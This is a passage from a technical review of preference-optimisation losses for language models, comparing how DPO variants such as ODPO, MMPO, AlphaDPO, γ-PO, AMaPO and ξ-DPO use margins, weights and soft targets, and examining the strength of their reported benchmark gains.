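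These differences are small, and Wang and colleagues used RewardBench itself to choose among saved versions of each model, which can exaggerate them. They also used the grades 1, 2 and 3 directly as margins, without testing smaller ones such as Meta's. This puts the margin at a greater disadvantage than the weight, because multiplying all the margins by a constant changes the relative influence of the pairs, while Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the weights.

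Wang and colleagues explain the result by comparing losses. If Δ is 1 and the grade is 3, the model ranks the pair correctly, but the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is only 0.94. They suggest that the high loss could push the model away from correct predictions. It cannot do so directly, because reducing the margin loss on a pair always widens that pair's gap. Any harm would have to come through other pairs that share the same parameters.

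The gradient offers a better explanation. Suppose the model misranks two pairs by the same amount, with Δ = −3, and annotators graded one winner "much better" and the other "slightly better". The margin loss gives the pairs gradient weights of 0.998 and 0.982, so the grade makes almost no difference. The weighted loss gives them 2.86 and 0.95. When Δ is 3 for both pairs, the margin loss gives 0.5 and 0.119, a ratio of about four to one. Correcting misranked pairs raises a score like RewardBench's, but a margin uses the grade mainly on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A weight keeps the same three-to-one ratio at every value of Δ.

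The weight's advantage did not carry over to DPO. Wang and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model with DPO versions of the three losses. The length-controlled win rates were 40.4% for the plain loss, 41.1% for the margin loss and 41.0% for the weighted loss, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points.

The margin run used β = 0.001, so the three grades set targets of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 for the log-ratio gap h. Even an h of 50 would produce a reward gap of only 0.05, so the gradient weights would stay close to their initial values of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The margin would then act as a mild, nearly constant weight on each pair.

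### What the logarithm in ODPO does

ODPO's offset is α · f(d), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. In the main experiments of Amini and colleagues, α is 1 and f is the natural logarithm, which gives

−log σ(Δ − log d) = log(1 + e^(log d − Δ)) = log(1 + d·e^(−Δ)).

Plain DPO is the case d = 1. If d is above 1, the offset is positive and works like an ordinary margin. If d is below 1, the offset is negative, so the pair is already past its target when training begins.

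The gradient weight is d/(d + e^Δ), which at the start of training is d/(1 + d). This initial weight is 0.5 for d = 1, as in plain DPO, 0.67 for d = 2, 0.09 for d = 0.1 and 0.01 for d = 0.01. The offset can at most double a pair's initial weight, but it can reduce it nearly to zero. Later in training, when Δ is large, the loss is approximately d·e^(−Δ), or d times the plain DPO loss, so the logarithmic offset behaves like the weighted loss of Wang and colleagues.

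Which pairs lose weight depends on the units of the scores. Multiplying every score by 100 would add log 100, or 4.6, to every offset, and a near-tie that had been nearly ignored could then receive a large positive margin. The three experiments of Amini and colleagues use different scales:

| Experiment | Source of the scores | Range of d | Range of the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, same sentiment | Sentiment classifier | 0 to 0.5 | Below −0.69 |
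| Movie reviews, opposite sentiments | Sentiment classifier | 1 to 2 | 0 to 0.69 |
| Toxicity | Toxicity classifier | 0 to 1, if the scores are probabilities | 0 or below |
| Summaries | Human grades from 1 to 7 | 1 to 6 | 0 to 1.79 |

Amini and colleagues' scoring method splits the movie reviews into two groups. A positive review scores 1 plus the classifier's probability for "positive", which is at least 0.5, and a negative review scores 1 minus the probability for "negative". Positive reviews therefore score between 1.5 and 2, and negative ones between 0 and 0.5. The offset sharply reduces the weight of pairs with the same sentiment and only slightly increases the weight of the others. So apart from those on summaries, the experiments mostly test the effect of giving near-ties less weight.

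### ODPO's results

In the movie-review test, ODPO's better trade-offs between reward and divergence also show in the averages that Amini and colleagues report for β = 0.5, where the reward is the classifier's average probability of positive sentiment:

| Preference pairs | Reward, DPO | Reward, ODPO | KL divergence, DPO | KL divergence, ODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
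| 7,500 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 4.13 | 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 32.3 | 18.7 |

The offset raised the reward at every size while keeping the model closer to its starting point on average. A loss that only required wider gaps would normally move the model further, so this pattern suggests that discounting near-ties matters. But the evidence on divergence is weak, because the 90% intervals for the two methods overlap at all three sizes. In the separate test of α, which also used 7,500 pairs and β = 0.5, larger values of α instead produced more divergence.

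Changing f gives clearer evidence. With 5,000 pairs, Amini and colleagues compared log d with the unscaled gap d and with the difference between the logarithms of the two scores. All three versions outperformed DPO. Models reached a reward of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4 with log d, but needed a divergence of about 1 with the unscaled gap. The difference of logarithms fell in between. The unscaled gap is always positive, so it gives every pair at least as much weight as plain DPO does, ranging from 0.5 to 0.88 at the start of training. Log d, which had the best trade-off between reward and divergence, is the only version that reduces the weight of near-ties towards zero.

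For the toxicity test, Amini and colleagues used the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and prompts chosen for their toxicity. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced output toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost by half and accounted for all of the best trade-offs. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly caught up, and ODPO's share of the best trade-offs fell to 57%. Because only 1,000 more pairs made this difference, DPO's failures at the smaller sizes may reflect how sensitive these runs were to small changes more than a lasting weakness of DPO.

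In both tests, the same classifier chose the winners, supplied the scores and measured the results, so its scores contained no errors relative to the goal. Human ratings cannot be free of such errors.

The summarisation test used human grades. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts about relationships. GPT-4 then compared the two methods' summaries of 100 new posts at five sampling temperatures, which control how random the generated text is:

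| Sampling temperature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODPO's win rate against DPO | 51% | 50% | 62% | 48% | 57% |

With 100 comparisons, the standard error of each figure is about 5 points. The average is 53.6%, and only the 62% is clearly above 50%. One such result in five is not strong evidence. The one experiment with human grades, in which no offset was negative, therefore gives the weakest evidence for ODPO.

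### A target instead of a minimum

A score gap can also say how wide the reward gap should be, with too wide counting as an error as well as too narrow. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO), convert d into a probability t = σ(kd), where k sets how decisive a given score gap is. The loss then includes both possible labels:

−t log σ(Δ) − (1 − t) log σ(−Δ).

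This is the average DPO loss for a pair on which a share t of judges prefers the winner, so it is lowest at Δ = kd. If kd is 1, t is 73%. The loss has its minimum at a finite Δ even when each pair has a single rating, whereas the logistic loss then has no such minimum, whatever the margin. In the worked pair, Δ is 0.4, so training would widen the gap if kd were 1 and narrow it if kd were 0.2.

If every pair reached its target, differences in implicit reward would equal k times the differences in score. The policy would then be the best one for that score, and the preference labels would add no information.

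Kim and colleagues compared MMPO with DPO on two datasets. GPT-4 supplied the scores in UltraFeedback, and in SHP, a collection of answers from Reddit, they came from users' votes. The measure was MT-bench, on which GPT-4 marks answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10:

| Model | Scores from | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | GPT-4 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B | GPT-4 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
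| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B | Reddit votes | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B | Reddit votes | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains are much larger with Reddit votes. On those data, plain DPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score below the 6.84 it had before preference training.

The gains with GPT-4's scores may be noise. When Kim and colleagues removed the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs with tied scores, plain DPO's result fell from 7.40 to 6.93. They take this as a sign that filtering discards useful examples. But removing 65% of the pairs gave a slightly higher 7.07, so results probably vary by a few tenths between runs.

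Using the same soft target for every pair, either 90% or 80%, gave 7.12, below plain DPO, so soft targets alone do not account for the gains.

MMPO also limited the growth of the reward gaps. During a third pass through UltraFeedback, plain DPO's gaps on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-bench score fell, while MMPO's gaps stayed moderate and its score rose. Kim and colleagues also tested separate reward models by having them choose the best of up to 256 candidate answers. The plain reward models' choices stopped improving after 64 candidates, but the choices of models trained with soft targets kept improving. Llama 2's margins, by contrast, pushed scores towards the extremes.

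### Five losses on the same two pairs

The methods described so far use the same number d in different places. The table compares their gradient weights for a near-tie (d = 0.1) and a clear win (d = 2), both at the start of DPO training and when the reward gap has reached 2. For MMPO, k is 1.

| Loss | Near-tie, Δ = 0 | Clear win, Δ = 0 | Near-tie, Δ = 2 | Clear win, Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
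| Plain DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margin d | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Offset log d | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Weight d | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Soft target | 0.02 | 0.38 | −0.36 | 0 |

At the start, the clear win gets 1.7 times as much weight as the near-tie when d is a margin, 7 times when log d is the offset, 15 times with the soft target and 20 times when d is a weight. ODPO with a logarithm is therefore closer to a weighted loss than to a margin of size d, although its formula looks like a margin. In the last two columns, only the soft target reverses direction, pulling the near-tie's gap back towards 0.1.

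### Comparing preferences with each other

Annotators who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent scores. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid scores by asking an annotator which of two preferences is stronger. The preferences can concern different prompts. If A beats B more clearly than C beats D, the reward gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B:

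−log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak).

The loss treats the weaker pair's gap as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. Otherwise, the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues calculate the gap with a slowly updated copy of the policy and limit the gap to between 0 and 10, because training was unstable without a limit.

The experiments used two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. In the iterative version, every preference appears as the stronger one equally often. The random version draws preferences at random and makes twice as many comparisons as there are preferences. Each preference then appears in about four comparisons, but training updates the model only on the stronger member of each. The strongest preferences are therefore trained on about four times, the median one twice and the weakest hardly at all, so random pairing weights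 the preferences as well as adding a margin.

Chittepu and colleagues compared these versions with four others on UltraFeedback, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, β = 0.1 and six random seeds. In the first column, a separate reward model is the judge.

| Method | Win rate against plain DPO | Length-controlled win rate | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | – | 11.7% | 71.2% |
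| Fixed margin of 1 | 54.9% | 11.7% | 71.2% |
| Score gap as margin | 61.3% | 12.4% | 71.9% |
| Score gap as weight | 53.7% | 11.0% | 72.1% |
| Compared preferences, iterative | 57.8% | 12.3% | 80.0% |
| Compared preferences, random | 62.4% | 14.2% | 71.1% |

The score-gap margin is the same as ODPO with f(d) = d and α = 1. It did much better here than the weighted loss, the reverse of the result for reward models in HelpSteer2-Preference. The reward-model test measures how well a model ranks existing responses, while the test here measures the quality of new ones. The weighted loss was still marginally ahead on held-out accuracy.

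The amount of training also affects the comparison. After a second pass through the data, the weighted loss's win rate rose to 59.5%, while the score-gap margin's fell to 56.1%. A larger margin keeps the gradient strong for longer, so part of the score-gap margin's lead after one pass may reflect faster progress. Random pairing's result is harder to explain this way, because it takes as many training steps as two passes and its 62.4% win rate was higher than any other loss achieved after one or two passes.

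In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 compared preferences drawn from a sample of 5,000. Random pairing won 62.2% of comparisons against plain DPO, and the score-gap margin won 56.9%. Their length-controlled win rates were closer, at 11.1% and 10.4%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### What errors in the ratings do

Ratings are noisy, and choosing the winner by score biases d upwards. Suppose two responses are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The scores will differ by 1.13 on average. The response with the higher score becomes the winner, and the difference becomes d, even though it is entirely noise.

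Using a gap of 1.13 as the margin raises the pair's initial gradient weight from 0.5 under plain DPO to 0.76, so the model learns more from this meaningless label. The logarithmic offset gives a weight of 0.53, close to plain DPO's. With k set to 1, MMPO's soft target gives 0.26 and stops widening the implicit reward gap once it reaches 1.13.

If a rare mistake produces a gap of 9 on a ten-point scale, the weighted loss gives that pair nine times the influence of a pair with a gap of 1. The margin and the logarithmic offset cannot raise any pair's gradient weight above 1, and the soft target's initial weight cannot exceed 0.5. A short scale limits the damage to a weighted loss, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, where the weights range only from 1 to 3. Wang and colleagues argue that their weights protect against wrong labels, because annotators seldom pick the wrong winner when one response is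 much better.

Small score gaps can still be meaningful, though. The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference rated each response separately for helpfulness and also compared the two directly. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, they consistently preferred one response. A method that discounts pairs with small score gaps would lose those preferences.

An annotator who compares preferences can make a different kind of error, naming the weaker preference as the stronger. GPT-4.1's answers matched the order of UltraFeedback's score gaps 75% of the time. When Chittepu and colleagues flipped labels at random, win rates fell as the share of flipped labels rose. The iterative version's accuracy on held-out pairs did not fall, even when half the labels were flipped, which left them with no information. Its 80% in the table therefore probably comes from training more often on weak preferences,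 not from the information in the labels.

They also tested label errors that are more likely when the two responses are close in quality, keeping the correct label with probability σ(difference/τ). With random pairing, the win rate was 56% at τ = 1 and 59% at τ = 16, and they conclude that the method is robust. But if the differences are in UltraFeedback's points, none can exceed 9, so at τ = 16 even a pair with the largest possible difference has a 36% chance of being mislabelled, and a pair that differs by 2 points has a 47% chance.

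Nearly random labels thus did no worse than fairly accurate ones. With random labels, each pair's margin is the reward gap of an unrelated pair, which is similar to using a fixed margin. A model trained with a fixed margin of 1 won 55% of comparisons after one pass through the data and 58% after two, about the same as these noisy runs. Accurate labels may account for the few points between these results and the 62.4% in the table.

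Cleaning the ratings can matter as much as choosing the loss. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar grades, then discarded the 10% of pairs where those three differed by more than two points. When they put the discarded pairs back, their best weighted model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, the same as a model trained with the plain loss on the cleaned data. Using all the annotators' grades as well lowered it further, to 92.3.

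## Can the margin be set from the model's own probabilities?

Ratings cost money and contain errors, while training already computes the model's log-probabilities on every pair. Four methods derive the margin from them. All four build on SimPO's reward, so in this section Δ is SimPO's reward gap, which is β times the difference between the winner's and the loser's average log-probability per token.

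A small or negative Δ has two possible explanations. The model may not have learned the pair yet, which calls for a larger margin, or the label may be wrong, which calls for a smaller one. The log-probabilities alone cannot settle which it is, and the methods make opposite bets:

| Method | What sets the margin | Misranked pair | Well-ranked pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDPO | Change since the reference policy | Usually a smaller margin | Usually a larger margin |
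| γ-PO | Δ compared with recent pairs | Smaller margin | Larger margin |
| AMaPO | Δ compared with the batch average | Larger margin | No margin |
| ξ-DPO | A quantile of the initial gaps, as ratios | Gradient grows with the shortfall | Almost no gradient past the target |

### AlphaDPO: distance from the reference policy

Wu and colleagues keep SimPO's constant γ and add a term that differs between pairs. The AlphaDPO loss is

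−log σ(Δ − sg[γ + αM*]).

Here M is βh, DPO's reward gap, which measures how far training has moved the winner relative to the loser. M* is M minus its average over the training data, divided by its standard deviation. The stop-gradient, sg, makes the optimiser treat the margin as a constant. Setting α to 0 gives SimPO.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the published settings are γ = 0.6 and α = 0.2. A pair with M two standard deviations below average then has a margin of 0.2, and a pair two above has a margin of 1.0. If Δ is −1 for the first pair and 2 for the second, their gradient weights are 0.77 and 0.27, compared with 0.83 and 0.20 under a constant margin of 0.6. Wu and colleagues intend this shift in weight from the misranked pair to the well-ranked one, because they want the model to learn more from pairs on which its reward estimate is right. However, M can be high for a pair that is still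 misranked if the reference policy ranked it very badly.

The link to divergence comes from TDPO, an earlier method whose margin compares how far the policy has moved from the reference along each response. TDPO measures this with a KL divergence at every token position, averaging over all possible next tokens. Wu and colleagues replace each average with the log-ratio of the one token that appears in the response, which turns TDPO's margin into M. This approximation is rough because a log-ratio can be negative, unlike a KL divergence. In their appendix proof, they also derive −M but then write M, although the version in the main text has the right sign.

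The margin needs a stop-gradient. For two responses of 400 tokens each, raising the winner's log-probability by 1 raises Δ by β/400 and the margin by αβ/s, where s is the standard deviation of M. If gradients flowed through the margin, with s held constant, the margin would rise faster than Δ whenever s was below 400α (80 at α = 0.2), and training would push the winner's probability down. Early in training s is close to 0, because the policy has barely moved. When Wu and colleagues removed the stop-gradient, the length-controlled win rate of one Llama 3 model fell from 58.7% to 2.7%. Mistral's fell only from 32.3% to 27.2%, so removing the stop-gradient does not always cause a collapse.

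With the stop-gradient in place, AlphaDPO beat SimPO by 1.0 to 3.1 points on four models. The average gain is 2.25 points, less than the 3 the paper states. The KL divergence from the reference policy stayed level or fell slightly as α rose, so the gains did not come from moving further from that policy.

The ablations leave it unclear why the method works. Wu and colleagues also tried a margin that rises as the reference policy's preference for the winner grows, and one that falls as it grows. On Llama 3 both gave a win rate of 56.3%, slightly above SimPO's 55.6%. On Mistral the falling margin did better, at 32.2% against 28.6%.

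### γ-PO: a fixed budget of margin

Sun and colleagues start from the view that a small gap signals an ambiguous pair with an unreliable label. Their method, γ-PO, takes about 256 recent reward gaps, from the current batch and a queue of earlier ones, and gives each pair a share p_i of a fixed total margin:

γ_i = n · p_i · γ₀,

where n is the number of pairs. The shares minimise the average margin loss plus τ times the KL divergence between p and equal shares. Because the shares add up to 1, the average margin stays at γ₀, and one pair's margin can grow only if another's shrinks.

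Increasing a pair's margin γ_i raises its loss at the rate σ(γ_i − Δ_i), which is also the pair's gradient weight. This rate is higher for misranked pairs than for well-ranked ones, so the minimisation moves margin to the well-ranked pairs. The algorithm solves for the margins first, then updates the policy using them in place of the constant γ₀.

Setting the derivative to zero shows how far the margins can spread. The solution is

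γ_i = C · γ₀ · e^(−(γ₀/τ) · σ(γ_i − Δ_i)),

with the same constant C for every pair. Since σ lies between 0 and 1, the largest margin can exceed the smallest by a factor of at most e^(γ₀/τ). For Llama 3, the paper lists γ₀ = 0.4 and τ = 10, which caps the spread at 4%. A 4% change in a margin of 0.4 alters a pair's gradient weight by at most 0.004.

The listed 0.4 may be the ratio γ/β, since it goes with β = 10 and is close to the ratio of 0.30 that Meng and colleagues used there. γ₀ would then be 4, and the margins could differ by up to 49%. For Qwen2.5-7B, where the listed γ₀ is 0.3 and τ is 3, the margins could differ by up to 11% if 0.3 is γ₀ itself, or by up to a factor of 2.7 if it is the ratio.

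γ-PO raised SimPO's length-controlled win rate by 1.1 points on Llama 3, 1.9 on Mistral, 1.1 on Gemma 2 and 5.7 on Qwen2.5, with standard errors of about 1.4 points on the raw win rates. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts for which GPT-4 also judges the responses, the gains were 2.2 to 6.7 points. If the experiments used the settings exactly as listed, the margins varied too little to explain gains this large, and tuning or variation between runs would be likelier causes. The value of τ chosen for Gemma 2 is the one at which its scores on these two benchmarks peak.

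Sun and colleagues tested robustness by reversing some of Mistral's training labels at random. The table averages the three win rates they report:

| Labels reversed | SimPO | γ-PO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 29.0% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 24.9% | 26.3% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 23.1% | 24.7% | 1.6 |

γ-PO stayed ahead, but its lead did not grow with the noise, as it should if the method worked mainly by discounting wrong labels.

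γ-PO is also presented as a form of label smoothing, which assumes that a share ε of labels is wrong. But on a correctly ranked pair, lowering the margin reduces the loss, while label smoothing increases it. The formula given for ε therefore produces a negative error rate on such pairs. For example, when Δ = 1 and γ₀ = 0.4, lowering the margin by 0.1 corresponds to an error rate of −3%.

### AMaPO's case against fixed margins

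Deng and colleagues make the opposite bet, in keeping with their objection that existing margins overtrain correctly ranked pairs and undertrain misranked ones. To compare methods, they move DPO's reference term into the margin, so that "correctly ranked" means the winner has the higher reward under the current model alone. Four cases follow:

| Current ranking | Gap at or above the margin | Gap below the margin |
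|---|---|---|
| Correct | Case 1: small update, ideal | Case 2: large update, "overfitting" |
| Wrong | Case 3: small update, "underfitting" | Case 4: large update, ideal |

DPO can produce all four cases because its built-in margin is negative whenever the reference policy favours the loser. Early in training, the worked pair has a gap of −0.1 and a margin of −0.2, so it falls in case 3. SimPO can produce case 2 but not case 3, because its γ is positive and a misranked pair always falls short of it.

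The ideal margin, in their account, is the true reward gap for pairs that fall short of it and zero for the rest. Nobody knows the true gap, so AMaPO (November 2025) substitutes the batch's average Δ, written μ. With s as the batch's standard deviation, each pair gets a score

g = max( ((μ − Δ)/s) · μ, 0 ).

The margin is β · e^g if g is positive and 0 otherwise, again with a stop-gradient. Deng and colleagues justify the exponential by linking it to perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model and is the exponential of the average negative log-probability.

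### One batch through the formula

This example uses β = 2 and four pairs with gaps of −1, 0.4, 1 and 1.6. The gaps have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.96. The last two columns give the gradient weights.

| Δ | Score g | AMaPO margin | SimPO, γ = 1 | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.78 | 4.35 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 2.11 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

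AMaPO shifts weight away from the best-ranked pairs, but the second pair, which the model already ranks correctly, gains the most. Its share of the total weight rises from 27% to 37%, while the misranked pair's share rises from 37% to 44%. The second pair now has a gap of 0.4 and a margin of 2.11, a situation that Deng and colleagues call overfitting.

The cause is a jump in the formula at the average. Since e^g is at least 1, the margin is at least β for a pair just below the average and zero for a pair just above it. If the second pair's gap rose from 0.4 to 0.6, its weight would fall from 0.85 to 0.35. The jump also makes the targets high. Every nonzero AMaPO margin, divided by β, is at least 1 in average log-probability per token, while the highest target among SimPO's published settings is 0.8.

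If the batch average μ is negative, the formula as written gives a margin to the wrong pairs, because the product ((μ − Δ)/s) · μ is then positive for pairs above the average. For example, lowering all four gaps by 1 gives −2, −0.6, 0 and 0.6, with an average of −0.5. The best-ranked pair gets a margin of 3.54 and a weight of 0.95, while the worst gets no margin and a weight of 0.88. This could happen often at the start of training. Fan and colleagues found that the median initial gap was about zero on four preference datasets, so a small batch could easily have a negative average. The problem should fade as training raises the average.

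### AMaPO's results

Deng and colleagues trained four models and tested them on RM-Bench, which measures whether a model ranks a better answer above a subtly worse one. In the benchmark's hard comparisons, the better answer has the less attractive style.

| Model | RM-Bench average, SimPO | RM-Bench average, AMaPO | Hard, SimPO | Hard, AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 56.5% | 58.1% | 23.5% | 25.4% |
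| Llama-3-8B-Base | 56.9% | 58.6% | 23.3% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 54.9% | 55.5% | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 55.7% | 56.5% | 22.4% | 24.0% |

AMaPO gained between 0.6 and 1.7 points on average. Compared with AlphaDPO, which takes the opposite approach, it was 0.3 points behind on one model and 0.3 to 1.5 points ahead on the others. Accuracy on the hard comparisons was below 26%, well under the 50% expected by chance, so these models usually rank the better-styled wrong answer higher. In mathematics and code, every method's accuracy was between 51% and 56%.

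A second test used pairs from UltraFeedback with new prompts and with answers from models absent from the training data. AMaPO's accuracy was 83.0% on Mistral-Base and 90.9% on Mistral-Instruct, compared with SimPO's 75.9% and 85.6%. On the two Llama models, it led by about 1 percentage point or less.

For generated text, the length-controlled and raw win rates were:

| Model | Length-controlled, SimPO | Length-controlled, AMaPO | Raw, SimPO | Raw, AMaPO |
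|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 21.5% | 24.3% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 22.0% | 26.4% | 20.3% | 21.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 32.1% | 34.5% | 34.8% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | 46.1% | 40.5% | 41.3% |

The raw win rates hardly changed. AMaPO's answers were shorter, by 11% on Llama-3-8B-Base, which raises its win rate after correction for length. On MATH, a set of competition problems, AMaPO scored below SimPO on all four models; the largest drop was from 2.5% to 1.3%. Deng and colleagues suggest that a margin on correctly ranked pairs may help a model write correct mathematics, which would count against AMaPO's main idea.

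The ablations test that idea more directly. The version "without zero" no longer removes the margin from above-average pairs.

| Version | Llama-3-8B-Base | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Full AMaPO | 26.4% | 46.1% |
| Without dividing by the standard deviation | 24.8% | 44.2% |
| Without the exponential | 24.0% | 47.1% |
| Without either | 20.7% | 47.2% |
| Without zero | 22.3% | 48.6% |

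On the base model, every component seems to help. On the instruction-tuned model, three of the four reduced versions had a higher length-controlled win rate than the full method. The best version, at 48.6% against 46.1% for the full method, kept training well-ranked pairs with a margin. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so this lead could be chance, and the same version scored lower on MT-Bench, at 6.7 against 7.2. Still, these results do not support the claim that margins on correctly ranked pairs are wasted.

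The results also depend on the number of pairs used to compute the average. As this number increased from 16 to 32 to 64, accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 24.5% to 25.4% to 25.8%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 27.9% to 26.4% to 22.1%. Deng and colleagues present these results as evidence of robustness. At 64 pairs, however, AMaPO's win rate is only 0.1 points above SimPO's 22.0%, so the gain on this model depends on a setting that should only affect how precisely the average is estimated.

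### ξ-DPO: one ratio in place of β and γ

Fan and colleagues take a different route in ξ-DPO (May 2026). They give every pair the same target but measure the gap as a ratio. With a_w and a_l as the average log-probabilities per token of the winner and loser, the ratio is

ρ = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|,

and the loss is [LeakyReLU(ξ − ρ)]². Multiplying both rewards by β would change the top and bottom of the ratio equally, so β cancels. Log-probabilities are never positive, so ρ lies between −1 and 1. The worked pair starts at −1.4 for the winner and −2.0 for the loser, which gives 0.6/3.4, or 0.18.

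With a target ξ of 0.35, the loser's average log-probability must be about twice as far below zero as the winner's, and with a target of 0.9 it must be 19 times as far.

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope. Below the target, the loss is therefore an ordinary squared error, and its gradient grows with the shortfall. With ξ = 0.35, the gradient with respect to ρ has magnitude 1.1 for a misranked pair at ρ = −0.2 and 0.1 for a correctly ranked pair at ρ = 0.3. Above the target, a plain squared loss such as IPO's would pull the gap back down. A LeakyReLU slope of 0.01, a common default, makes that pull 10,000 times weaker.

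The stop-gradient applies to the denominator |a_w + a_l|, so each pair's gradient keeps its direction but its size is divided by the denominator. Pairs of likely responses therefore get larger gradients. In Fan and colleagues' example, one pair has average log-probabilities of −1 and −3, and another has −10 and −30. Both ratios are 0.5, but the first pair's gradient is ten times as large.

To choose ξ, they compute ρ for every training pair under the initial model and take a high quantile. They use the 95th percentile when a strong reward model has labelled the data, because they expect its pairs to be close in quality, and the 99.9th when a weaker one has. Length-controlled win rates were:

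| Model | ξ | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.90 | 40.2% | 43.8% | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.45 | 20.3% | 30.2% | 32.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, stronger labels | 0.35 | 51.9% | 55.6% | 58.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.28 | 70.4% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 75.4% |

ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points and led AlphaDPO on three of the four models. It also has one setting to choose instead of SimPO's two, and small changes to the quantile made little difference. Moving from the 95th to the 90th percentile cost 1.1 points on Llama 3 with the stronger labels, and moving from the 99.9th to the 97th cost 0.8 on Mistral.

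Choosing the wrong category hurts performance much more. The Llama 3 model with stronger labels fell from 57.5% to 19.2% with the 99.9th percentile and produced repetitive text. Mistral fell from 33.2% to 29.3% with the 95th percentile, which put it below SimPO.

A developer cannot tell from the initial gaps which category applies. The two Llama 3 datasets have nearly the same distribution, with 95th percentiles of 0.33 and 0.35 and 99th percentiles of 0.60 and 0.64. The pairs that were supposed to be closer have slightly wider gaps. Yet a target of 0.90 worked on one dataset, while the equivalent quantile ruined training on the other. The difference must lie in the labels. More consistent labels may let the model move towards an extreme target, while noisier ones produce conflicting updates that hold it back. Whatever the reason, a developer has to know how good the labels are before the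 quantile rule can help.

The cut-off matters more than the quantile. Without LeakyReLU, the win rate on Llama 3 with stronger labels fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% of the model before preference training. A strict cut-off, with no gradient above the target, gave 57.2%. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to the plain squared loss, which narrows gaps that are already wide. Only 5% of pairs start above the target, so most of the drop presumably comes later, as training pushes more pairs above it. But IPO also narrows wide gaps, and it reached 40.6% on the same data, so the drop probably also depends on something specific to the ratio or its target.

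### Hard pairs and wrong labels

If a model has learned to prefer accurate answers and an annotator marks the inaccurate answer in a pair as the winner, the pair's gap is strongly negative, as it is for a correctly labelled pair the model has failed to learn. AMaPO gives the mislabelled pair its largest margin. ξ-DPO gives it one of the largest gradients in the batch, and that gradient does not level off as a logistic weight does. Neither paper includes a test with deliberately reversed labels.

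AlphaDPO and γ-PO don't add to the problem, but they can do little to reduce it, because a margin barely changes the weight of a badly misranked pair. Discounting such a pair properly would take a large negative margin or a separate weight outside the logarithm. Both methods also carry a risk, because when the model is confidently wrong and the label is right, they reduce the margin on the pair that could correct the model's error.

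### The same data and the same judges

All four methods were developed on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly with prompts from UltraFeedback, and evaluated mainly with GPT-4 models as judges. The comparisons are less controlled than they appear in the tables, because the new methods' scores and the baselines' probably come from separate training and evaluation runs. The win rates reported in the AMaPO paper for DPO, IPO, SLiC-HF and SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal, and the ξ-DPO paper repeats AlphaDPO's figures for every earlier method.

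Such runs can differ even before any preference training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct starts with a length-controlled win rate of 24.0% in the AlphaDPO paper, 26.0% in the AMaPO paper and 28.2% in the γ-PO paper. This spread of 4.2 points is larger than most of the gains over SimPO reported for these methods. It may come partly from updates to the model, which Wu and colleagues mention, or from the version of the evaluation software, which Sun and colleagues found affects scores.

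Fan and colleagues also ran one test that didn't need an AI judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write database queries and checked whether each query returned the right result. Preference training raised accuracy from 51.0% to 68.7% with SimPO at its original settings, and to 69.0% with ξ-DPO.

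## Do margins help the model separate winning from losing responses?

In SimPO, a model trained with a larger margin ranks held-out pairs more accurately, but its writing improves only up to a point. Adding a constant margin to DPO itself mostly left the writing unchanged or made it worse. The biggest obstacle to a correct ranking is that the starting model strongly favours many of the losing responses, and a margin only partly overcomes this.

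### How rarely DPO corrects a ranking

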